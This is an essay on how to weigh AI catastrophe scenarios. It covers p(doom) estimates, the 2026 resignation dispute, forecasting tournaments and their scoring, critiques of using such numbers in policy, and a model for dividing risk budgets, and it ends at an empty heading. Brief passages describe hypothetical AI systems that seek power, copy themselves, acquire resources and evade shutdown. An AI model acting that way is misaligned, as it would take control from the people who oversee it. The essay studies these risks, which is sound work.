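# How seriously to take an AI risk scenario, and how likely it is

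## What it means to take an AI risk scenario seriously

Researchers and critics of artificial intelligence have described many ways it could cause a catastrophe, from a terrorist who designs a virus with a model's help to a system that escapes human control and kills everyone. Any such scenario raises two questions: how probable is it, and how much effort, attention or precaution should it get? Someone may think a disaster unlikely and still want thousands of people working to prevent it, or find it convincing but think preparation would achieve little. Public argument tends to merge the two questions, often by using a single number that AI researchers call p(doom), the probability a person gives to AI causing an existential catastrophe. People differ on what counts as doom. Some mean literal extinction, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and others include the collapse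 of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

### The dispute of September 2026

For years p(doom) figures circulated mostly among people who worked on AI. They reached a general audience after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on X and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade (Fortune, 2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) also reported that he considered the risk from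 existing models low and was worried about rapid advance and self-improvement.

A 10% estimate was unremarkable among insiders, whose estimates range from barely above zero to 99.99%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* attributed the alarm to a difference in how insiders and the public understand such numbers. Inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but almost nobody outside would accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster from a plane, a drug or a reactor. To many people, the figure therefore sounded much like a Boeing safety chief announcing, just before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. In the headline of his response, the computer scientist Cal Newport accused Anthropic of having just threatened to kill billions of people.

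Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, persuasively explains why people interpret the same number so differently. Among researchers who share these figures, "20%" means something like "unlikely but far from impossible". Most other people meet probabilities in rain forecasts, surgical odds and polls, where somebody has followed a known procedure to get them. So when experts give a figure in their own field, listeners reasonably assume they followed a procedure too. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who puts a portfolio's chance of going bust at 0.05% and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry, even if the guess was sincere.

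Some critics concluded that researchers should stop giving numbers. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that a stated probability implies both expertise and evidence, when nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". This criticism of the evidence is largely fair, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that such estimates are wild guesses. But it applies to an estimate of 0.01% as much as to one of 10%. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants people to keep warning about them without giving percentages. Shendruk goes further and treats talk of extinction as a distraction from present harms, but the weakness of the numbers alone doesn't show that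 attention should go elsewhere.

Valentine lists some other ways to word the warning, each with a drawback. A researcher can surround the number with caveats, but people who quote it usually drop them. Quoting the median from a survey is accurate but leaves out the researcher's own view. Saying "a small but serious chance" omits the estimate. Or the researcher can decline to give odds and say only that the risk is high enough to be the most important policy priority, which makes clear how much effort it deserves but not how likely it is.

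### The terms, in an ordinary house

A *scenario* describes one way events could unfold, step by step. For example, someone leaves a pan on the stove, the oil catches fire, and smoke fills the stairs while the family sleeps. A house can burn in many other ways, so this scenario is less likely than a house fire in general, even if the detail makes it feel more likely.

*Credence* is the probability a person assigns to something given their evidence. Every p(doom) is a credence. The owner of the house might put the chance of a destructive fire this year at 1 in 1,000, while an electrician who has seen the wiring might say 1 in 500. Both may have reasoned well, because they have different evidence.

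*Seriousness* is how much effort, attention or precaution a scenario gets or deserves. It is a matter of degree, and it depends on the price of each precaution as well as the odds. A homeowner who doesn't expect a fire still installs a smoke alarm, because alarms are cheap and a fire at night can kill, but doesn't hire a night watchman.

One way to set the amount is by *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the house is worth $300,000. At the owner's odds of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $300 a year. A fire insurance policy at $450 costs more than that, so on average the owner loses money by buying it. People still buy such policies, and they can be right to if losing the home would hurt them more than a thousand times as much as paying $450, as it would for most families. The values in the sum should reflect how much each outcome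 matters, which dollars measure only roughly.

*Decision relevance* is how much a scenario, or a better estimate of its probability, would change what one ought to do. The electrician's odds double the expected loss to $600, which makes the policy worth buying on financial grounds alone. An owner who had refused it because of the price should reconsider, while one who already has it learns more about the risk but has no reason to act differently.

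An accurate forecast can be irrelevant to a decision. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) retells a case from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden, who met strategists at a large maker of mainframe computers. They had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but had not thought hard about whether that power would sit in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles, which the company did not sell. Even a perfect forecast could have left them with the wrong strategy. Harford adds that people also make predictions for small talk, attention and reputation, where it hardly matters whether the number would change anyone's plans.

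The same gap appeared in the Coxon affair. Forlini (2026) reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon's post had passed 150 million views within two days, and that a friend of hers, an arts reporter, had asked what to do about the impending apocalypse. Forlini found no answer in the post. Coxon had named no project to shut down and no law to pass, and had addressed his main appeal to other researchers at the labs. The warning was highly relevant to someone deciding whether to start the next training run, but the arts reporter could believe all of it and still not know what to do.

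### Two opposite mistakes

It is a mistake to dismiss a scenario merely because it is unlikely. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and a sceptic about these dangers, has said that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as Axios reported. He may be right, but governments spend heavily on preventing nuclear war even though few people expect one in any given year, so a much less likely risk could still deserve a good deal of precaution. Low odds can be a sound reason for doing little if they are low enough or if nothing anyone could do would help, but calling a scenario unlikely doesn't show that either condition holds.

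The mathematician Timothy Gowers avoided this mistake when he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he explains that he did not share its founder's level of concern. He did not know how worried he ought to be, but with stakes this high he wanted as many people as possible thinking hard about the risk. He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. That is one thousandth of a world population of more than eight billion, so "0.1%" here means a tenth of a percentage point. The calculation does not use the total probability of extinction. It depends on whether mathematicians can achieve that reduction, which a person could doubt while accepting the arithmetic.

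The opposite mistake is to believe a scenario because it is important or widely discussed. A family that buys fire insurance has no new reason to think its wiring is faulty. An expected value calculation already includes the stakes as the value of the outcome, so raising the probability because the outcome would be terrible counts them twice.

Publicity is a poor guide too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's post with those of earlier researchers who resigned over safety. Jan Leike's nearly identical post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. The evidence for the danger may well have grown between February and September, but hardly a hundredfold. Lichtenberg suggests that part of the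 difference came from what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade": people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whatever the evidence, and so repeat it to others. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him over Sharma, or to disbelieve either of them.

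The importance of a risk can also make people less likely to believe in it, because they may avoid evidence for a belief that would be hard to act on. Gowers admits that for some time he avoided reading about extinction risk because he feared the obligations he would have to his young grandson if he came to think there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years. He had once put off reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for much the same reason, having heard that nobody could finish it and go on eating meat.

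Voters seem able to consider an AI catastrophe likely and do very little about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presented a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, taken a few months before Coxon's post. About 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction was likely and did not put AI in their top two. "Don't care" may be too harsh, since people can care about an issue without ranking it that high, and some of these voters may have seen nothing a government could usefully do. It is also unclear what odds they meant by "likely".

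### A "serious possibility" in 1951

American intelligence officers ran into that last problem in March 1951, when they issued National Intelligence Estimate 29-51, on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. They wrote that they could not determine which course the Kremlin would take, but that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". Almost fourteen years later, Sherman Kent, who had sat on the Board of National Estimates, described what followed in *Words of Estimative Probability*. A few days after publication, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said his own were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had agreed to the wording together,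 what odds they had meant. Each gave a slightly different answer, from about 20 to 80 at the low end to 80 to 20 at the high end.

No invasion came, but that does not show whose odds were best, since an event with a 65% chance fails to happen about one time in three. The word "serious" probably caused some of the confusion. An invasion that could start a wider war is a serious matter whether its probability is 20% or 80%, so everyone on the board could accept the word without agreeing on how likely the attack was. "A small but serious chance" of extinction is ambiguous in the same way.

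Kent proposed two fixes. When analysts could judge the odds, they should pick one of five phrases with fixed meanings, each with a stated margin: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%). When a matter was important but they could not judge the odds, they should write only "possible", with no adjective. The word alone would alert readers to the need for contingency plans without implying a probability, so long as analysts did not overuse it on trivial cases. Kent also noted that the fixed phrases could mislead, because a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, yet a reader who sees "improbable" will probably take it much less seriously than the writer intended.

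Kent's opponents, whom he nicknamed the "poets", replied that many readers would miss the precise meaning however carefully an analyst chose the words. Kent conceded the point and deplored it. Hubinger's post supports the poets' view for a reason neither side had discussed. He gave a number, so the odds he had in mind were clear, but people still misunderstood him because they couldn't tell from the number how he had reached it. Kent's office had faced the same problem. When officials insisted on figures that nobody could properly estimate, his colleagues labelled the results as planning assumptions. On one set of tables, they printed the warning across the figures in red, in case someone separated the tables from the caveats.

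The philosopher Isaac Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, uses "serious possibility" in a stricter sense, counting a claim as seriously possible for a person if nothing that person fully believes implies that it is false. How probable the claim is remains a separate judgement. Levi's sense is close to the modest sense of *plausible*, in which an AI scenario is plausible if present knowledge does not rule it out, whatever its odds. Levi adds that a person making a particular decision may set a serious possibility aside, without ruling it out, when the available options would turn out equally well if it were true.

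## How much a probability of AI catastrophe can tell a decision-maker

Hubinger's 10% estimate alarmed many people who could not tell how he had reached it. A forecaster can get a probability by counting past cases, calculating it from a trusted model, or using judgement. A minister or company board needs to know which method the forecaster used before giving the number any weight.

### Where a probability comes from

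Insurers price a driver's risk mostly by counting how often similar drivers in the same city have had accidents. Statisticians call such a set of comparable cases a *reference class*. Someone has to choose the class, and a different choice would give a somewhat different price, but the error is small enough for an insurer to accept.

People can calculate a probability from a model even when there are no past cases to count. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, give an example from a Sherlock Holmes story in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Before a stakeout, Holmes says the chance of catching his suspect is exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them. Given that, the odds follow by arithmetic.

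Estimates of asteroid risk combine both methods. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to larger ones that are too rare for anyone to have seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's harvests. In 2022 the scientist Jean-Marc Salotti estimated the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century at about 1 in 300 million.

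Forecasts about AI have to rely largely on judgement, but forecasters can organise that judgement by splitting a scenario into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for one route to disaster by 2070, and Rose Hadshar lists his estimates in an account written with the Forecasting Research Institute. He gave a 65% chance that people would become able to build sufficiently advanced AI systems at a feasible cost, and an 80% chance that they would have strong incentives to do so. He gave a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than ones that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use. Finally, he gave a 65% chance that some systems would then seek power on a scale that does, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. Each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying the four gives the probability of the whole route, about 14%.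 That result depends heavily on the judgement behind each figure, and a critic who halved all four would get less than 1%.

### The tournament of 2022

The most elaborate attempt to collect such judgements was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants included 89 *superforecasters*, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within a couple of years. The other 80 were experts, about 30 of them on AI. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers gave prizes for persuasive written reasons.

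Forecasting contests normally reward accuracy, but nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, and few participants will be alive in 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The organisers therefore used *reciprocal scoring* for questions beyond 2030. Each participant also predicted the answers of the other experts and superforecasters, and closer predictions scored higher. This rewards honest work if more effort brings people closer to the truth and they have no easier way to predict each other's answers.

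Participants counted AI as causing extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
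| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Individual forecasts varied much more widely than the medians suggest. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views through discussion over four months, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

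People who were good at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risks. The fifth of AI experts who were best at this gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, although that was only five people. Hadshar suggests that this could justify giving more weight to the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events. The two skills may not go together. The superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

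The experts were not a neutral sample either. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that about 42% of the experts, but 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives existential risk a high priority. So the 3% estimate attributed to AI experts comes only from those who agreed to spend months on the subject.

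An accompanying survey of 912 college graduates gives the best reason to distrust small percentages. Respondents who were asked for a percentage gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the organisers showed people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying by lightning, and asked for estimates in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

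Those answers differ by a factor of more than half a million. The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody knows how much each change contributed. People who think in percentages may rarely consider anything below 1%, while seeing a list of freak events encourages people to give very long odds. Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, so their answers would probably have differed less, but the organisers did not run the same comparison with them. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledged in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

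### The record so far, and newer panels

By mid-2025 the organisers could check forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. The clearest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the probability of that happening by then at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

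The two groups were about equally accurate once the organisers included the questions on climate technology, weapons and other subjects, and neither beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. Participants' accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they expected. The experts' higher estimates of extinction therefore don't clearly deserve more trust, since someone can foresee better AI systems without being any better at judging whether those systems will kill people.

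The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that panellists had raised their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale, since the first survey in summer 2025. The superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much as the experts did. The panel's new forecasts soon looked cautious too. In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

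The next survey, in May and June 2026, asked about catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and remained a capable assistant. The figure was 10% if AI progressed rapidly over that time and matched or beat the best humans at mental and physical work. Experts gave a 62% chance of a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.

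In late 2025, a team led from MIT asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, with anonymous feedback from their peers between rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reported that the experts judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. That looks far more alarming than the 1% the institute's panel gave by the same year, even with rapid progress, but much of the gap must come from the definition. The MIT team counted more than a million deaths as a catastrophe, but also losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

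Estimates also depend on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. People who thought the danger negligible would seldom have chosen to work in those fields, so the sample probably underrepresents their view.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

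Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay before most of these results, but their objection also applies to the newer panels. They object to governments using forecasts of AI extinction to justify burdensome policies, such as restrictions on the open release of AI models, but not to people making such forecasts as research or a company using them privately. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by pointing to past cases, a theory or a personal track record, but that none of these works for AI extinction.

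Past cases don't give a sound estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, because none is a close precedent. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of other species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

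Molly Hickman, who had analysed the tournament's data and later worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people also have to think about other events with little precedent. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, yet governments still need to ask how a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea would change the risk of their being used again. She also pointed to Metaculus's forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were publishing confident predictions both ways. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast improved as evidence arrived, but forecasters could draw on many earlier wars and on Russia's visible preparations, and they learned within weeks whether they were right. Forecasts of human extinction from AI have neither advantage, so the example is a better reason to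 make and revise them than to trust any particular estimate.

Theory cannot provide a probability of AI catastrophe because the unknowns concern technology and politics, for which nobody has equations like those for asteroids. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match people by estimating how much computation a human brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor call the assumptions behind this method tenuous and add that it does not address the risk of losing control of AI. A forecaster should also allow for the chance that the forecasting model is wrong, which cannot be calculated from the model itself.

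A policymaker might still trust an unexplained number from someone with a good forecasting record, but ordinary scoring methods barely penalize errors about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. Both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is the better forecaster, since G overstates the rarest risks by a factor of 10,000 or more. How many events would they have to forecast for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better?

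F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up one event in a hundred. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On an event that G overstates, G's expected extra penalty is the square of the difference between 1% and the true probability, which is at most 0.0001. Averaged over all events, the extra penalty is about 0.0000003, while chance gives the scores a variance of about 0.1 per event. Detecting the difference would therefore take on the order of a trillion forecasts. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

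Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect this kind of exaggeration from a track record. That is somewhat too strong, because their totals depend on F and G forecasting different events. If both forecast the same events, their scores are identical on the 99% where they agree, and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough to detect it. An examiner could also look only at G's 1% forecasts, where about five events in a thousand would happen instead of the expected ten. But nobody has a thousand events that resemble AI extinction, so their objection holds for that risk.

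Hickman suggested tracking who is repeatedly surprised by AI's progress and trusting them less. That is a sensible test of forecasts about progress, but the tournament's record gives little reason to extend it to forecasts of extinction. Longer forecasts sometimes succeed. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues checked predictions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and whose borders would change. Over periods of up to 25 years, the specialists on nuclear weapons beat both non-specialists and a simple forecast of no change, but specialists on borders did no better than non-specialists. The samples were small. About 12% of the possible nuclear changes and 23% of the border changes happened within 25 years, so these events, unlike extinction, were common enough to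 score.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. They raise a reasonable concern about who ends up in the sample, because they think people who see AI as immensely powerful are more likely to study it and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also argue that the logarithmic score pushes uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range, since it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens. But the score rewards people for reporting the average of their range, as a footnote in the essay acknowledges. Suppose someone thinks the true chance is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or one in 100. The average is about 0.34%, which is far above the middle value of 0.01% but is the right figure to use in an expected value calculation.

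Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument is that a government that limits what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and "a forecaster with a good record said 3%" isn't one. Numbers also may not convey what the forecaster meant. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she bewildered experts by describing herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think that experts turn vague fears into precise figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

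A reader of the essay asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase it. They favour policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk is high. Hickman similarly objected that "negligible" is an estimate too, and a vaguer one than a percentage.

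In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That principle is defensible for a liberal state, and it counts against any law whose case rests on one particular probability estimate. But it does not show that the risk is low, and the people an unrestricted technology might kill have not agreed to take that risk either.

### What a number can still do

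When Kent asked his colleagues for odds, he learned that they disagreed, but not which of them was right. Karger defends extinction forecasts on similar grounds. He says people at congressional hearings on AI often assume that the risk is big enough to matter without saying how big they think it is. Published estimates give them a starting point for explaining why they are more or less worried.

In a follow-up to the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from two groups, one that put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and another that put it at 0.12%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the question, and Karger believes they came to understand each other's arguments. They also looked for events by 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. The best one they found would, on average, narrow an initial gap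 of 25 percentage points by only about one point, so a government that postpones its decision until the experts agree may wait a long time.

The two groups also agreed that AI had about a 90% chance of outperforming people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. For the next thousand years, the worried group put the chance of a broader set of disasters, including the death of half of humanity, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if independent testers found by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. They gave that finding only a 1% chance, but a policymaker could decide in advance how to respond to it.

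A decision-maker can also compare a forecast probability with a limit on acceptable risk. IDM notes that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, and MIT Sloan describes the risks in the MIT survey as far above standard thresholds. The comparison is fair only if the limit and the forecast cover the same kind of event. For example, a limit meant for disasters that kill millions is not comparable with a forecast that also counts a $100 billion loss.

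The forecast must also make clear what it assumes about prevention. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The chance of an impact would be close to zero only because people would act, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they needn't. People who state a p(doom) seldom specify how much effort they expect others to put into prevention. The MIT team partly avoided this problem by asking for two estimates of each risk, one assuming business as usual and one assuming cost-effective precautions. With precautions, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five.

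Comparing an estimate with a limit on acceptable risk can help even if the estimate is imprecise. Suppose a government would accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of AI causing extinction this century. The tournament's two group medians, 0.38% and 3%, are both far above that limit, so the government doesn't have to choose between them. It would reach a different conclusion only if it believed the superforecasters who gave almost zero. If its limit were 1%, the answer would depend on which group it believed, and the forecasters' record so far gives it little basis for choosing.

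## What makes a scenario worth effort besides its probability

A catastrophe's probability is only part of what makes it worth preventing, so a government that cannot decide which forecasters to believe may still be able to decide how much to spend. If engineers put the chance of a serious flood at 5% a year, a town council considering a wall still needs to know how much damage a flood would do, how much the wall would lower the chance, and what the town has already built. Paying a hydrologist for a better estimate is worth the fee only if the answer could change what the council builds.

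A scenario's *stakes* are the damage it would do. Its *addressability* is how much a given amount of effort would reduce its probability. For example, spending $1 million on flood defenses might cut a town's chance of a flood by two percentage points, from 5% to 3%. Earlier work usually makes further work less effective. The town raises the lowest stretch of riverbank first, and by the tenth million dollars it may be adding height to a wall that already holds back all but the largest floods.

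The wall's expected benefit is the stakes multiplied by the reduction in probability, so the 5% doesn't appear in the calculation. That is why Gowers could put a value on cutting extinction risk by a tenth of a point without saying how large the risk was. But the probability often matters indirectly, through addressability. An engineer is more likely to know that a wall would stop 40% of floods than that it would cut the chance of a flood by two percentage points. Stopping 40% of floods cuts a 5% chance by two points, but a 0.5% chance by only 0.2. Similarly, Gowers's tenth of a point is a hundredth of a 10% risk, but half of a 0.2% risk. People who disagree about p(doom) will therefore often disagree about how much prevention could achieve, even if they expect it to remove the same share of the risk.

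### Dividing a budget among several risks

A philosopher and two computer scientists at Princeton, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a fixed budget among independent risks when any one of them could end humanity. The stakes are then the same for every risk, and the aim is to survive them all. For each risk, let *s* be the chance of surviving it with no further spending, *a* the amount by which the whole budget would raise that chance, and *v* the share of the budget it receives. The chance of surviving everything is the product

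(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ).

Spending a small share of the budget on one risk multiplies this product by 1 + (that share × *a*/*s*). The money therefore does the most good where *a*/*s* is highest, which is where *s*/*a*, which Elga and colleagues call the "complacency" appropriate to a risk, is lowest. Spending on a risk raises its *s*/*a*, and if that reaches the *s*/*a* of the next risk, the remaining money should be split between the two.

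The rule can favour the less likely of two catastrophes:

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 10% | 2% |
| Reduction if it gets the whole budget | 1 point | 1.5 points |
| Ratio s/a | 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 | 0.98 / 0.015 ≈ 65 |
| Chance of surviving both if it gets the whole budget | 0.91 × 0.98 = 0.8918 | 0.90 × 0.995 = 0.8955 |

Without any spending, the chance of surviving both risks is 0.882. Risk A is five times as likely as risk B, but the whole budget should go to B. Even after B receives all of it, B's ratio is only about 66, so A should never get a share.

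A scenario's probability still limits how much risk effort can remove. If B had only a 0.5% chance of happening, spending the budget on it could remove at most half a percentage point of risk, so the money should go to A. Spending it all on A would give a 0.9055 chance of surviving both scenarios, compared with 0.90 for eliminating B entirely.

The odds of survival also affect the ratio directly, though not by much unless they are poor. In the example, A would deserve the budget if spending could cut its risk by 1.4 points, slightly less than the 1.5 for B. The effect is far larger when survival is unlikely. Elga and colleagues imagine two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving, which gives a 1.6% chance of surviving both. Raising the 4% to 9% more than doubles that overall chance, to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% only doubles it, to 3.2%. If a fund's director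 could split the money, and each project's benefit were proportional to its share, the best division would be 60% to the first catastrophe and 40% to the second, for an overall chance of 3.92%.

Most published estimates of AI extinction risk are much less bleak than that. Raising your estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 25% lowers *s* from 0.99 to 0.75, which cuts the ratio by about a quarter if *a* stays the same. Doubling *a* would halve it. For anyone in that range, learning which precautions work could easily change the budget more than pinning down the probability.

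The model makes two simplifying assumptions that matter for AI. It treats the risks as independent, but a terrorist who designs a virus with an AI's help falls under both the AI and the biological budgets, and one precaution might address both risks. It also assumes that each extra dollar does as much good as the last. Returns usually diminish, as the flood wall shows, which is a reason to spread money more widely than the model implies.

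### How people divided the money

Elga and colleagues then tested whether people would find the best division on their own. They recruited Americans online and asked each to act as the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. Participants divided an imaginary $100 million among efforts to prevent three disasters, aiming to minimise the chance that any of them happened. They saw how likely each disaster was and how much spending the full sum on it would lower that probability. Not counting people who failed an attention check, the first experiment had 783 participants and the second had 1,289.

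Participants spread the money too evenly. On a measure that runs from 0 for putting everything on one disaster to about 1.10 for an equal three-way split, the best divisions averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. That comparison appears to use the average answer to each problem, so it may overstate how evenly individual participants spread the money. If half of them put everything on one disaster and half put everything on another, the average would be an even split between the two, even though nobody chose one.

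They also gave more money to disasters that spending could do more about, as they should have, but gave too little weight to the odds of survival. The researchers fitted a simple rule that gave each consideration its own weight. The weights were 2.98 for addressability and 3.63 for survival odds when they fitted the rule to the best divisions of the money, and 2.39 and 0.97 when they fitted it to what people did. People therefore gave addressability about four-fifths of the weight it deserved, and survival odds about a quarter.

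In the second experiment, the researchers tried to make the problem easier by telling one group the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. They told another group how much the full budget would multiply the chance of avoiding each disaster, which ranks the disasters correctly without further arithmetic. Neither change helped. In the group that saw the multipliers, 59% failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others, so those who passed were the people who had understood the task best, and even they did no better.

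These mistakes may matter less in practice than in the experiment. Neglecting the odds of survival does the most damage when survival is very unlikely, as it often was in the experiment's problems, which used survival chances from 1% to 99%. With estimates of AI risk at 25% or less, the same neglect would distort a budget only slightly. Some of the even spreading would also make sense if returns diminished, although participants had been told that returns were constant. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in overall existential risk, so that nobody has to do the multiplication. They have not yet tried this or run the experiments with policymakers.

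### What the tournament's forecasters would fund

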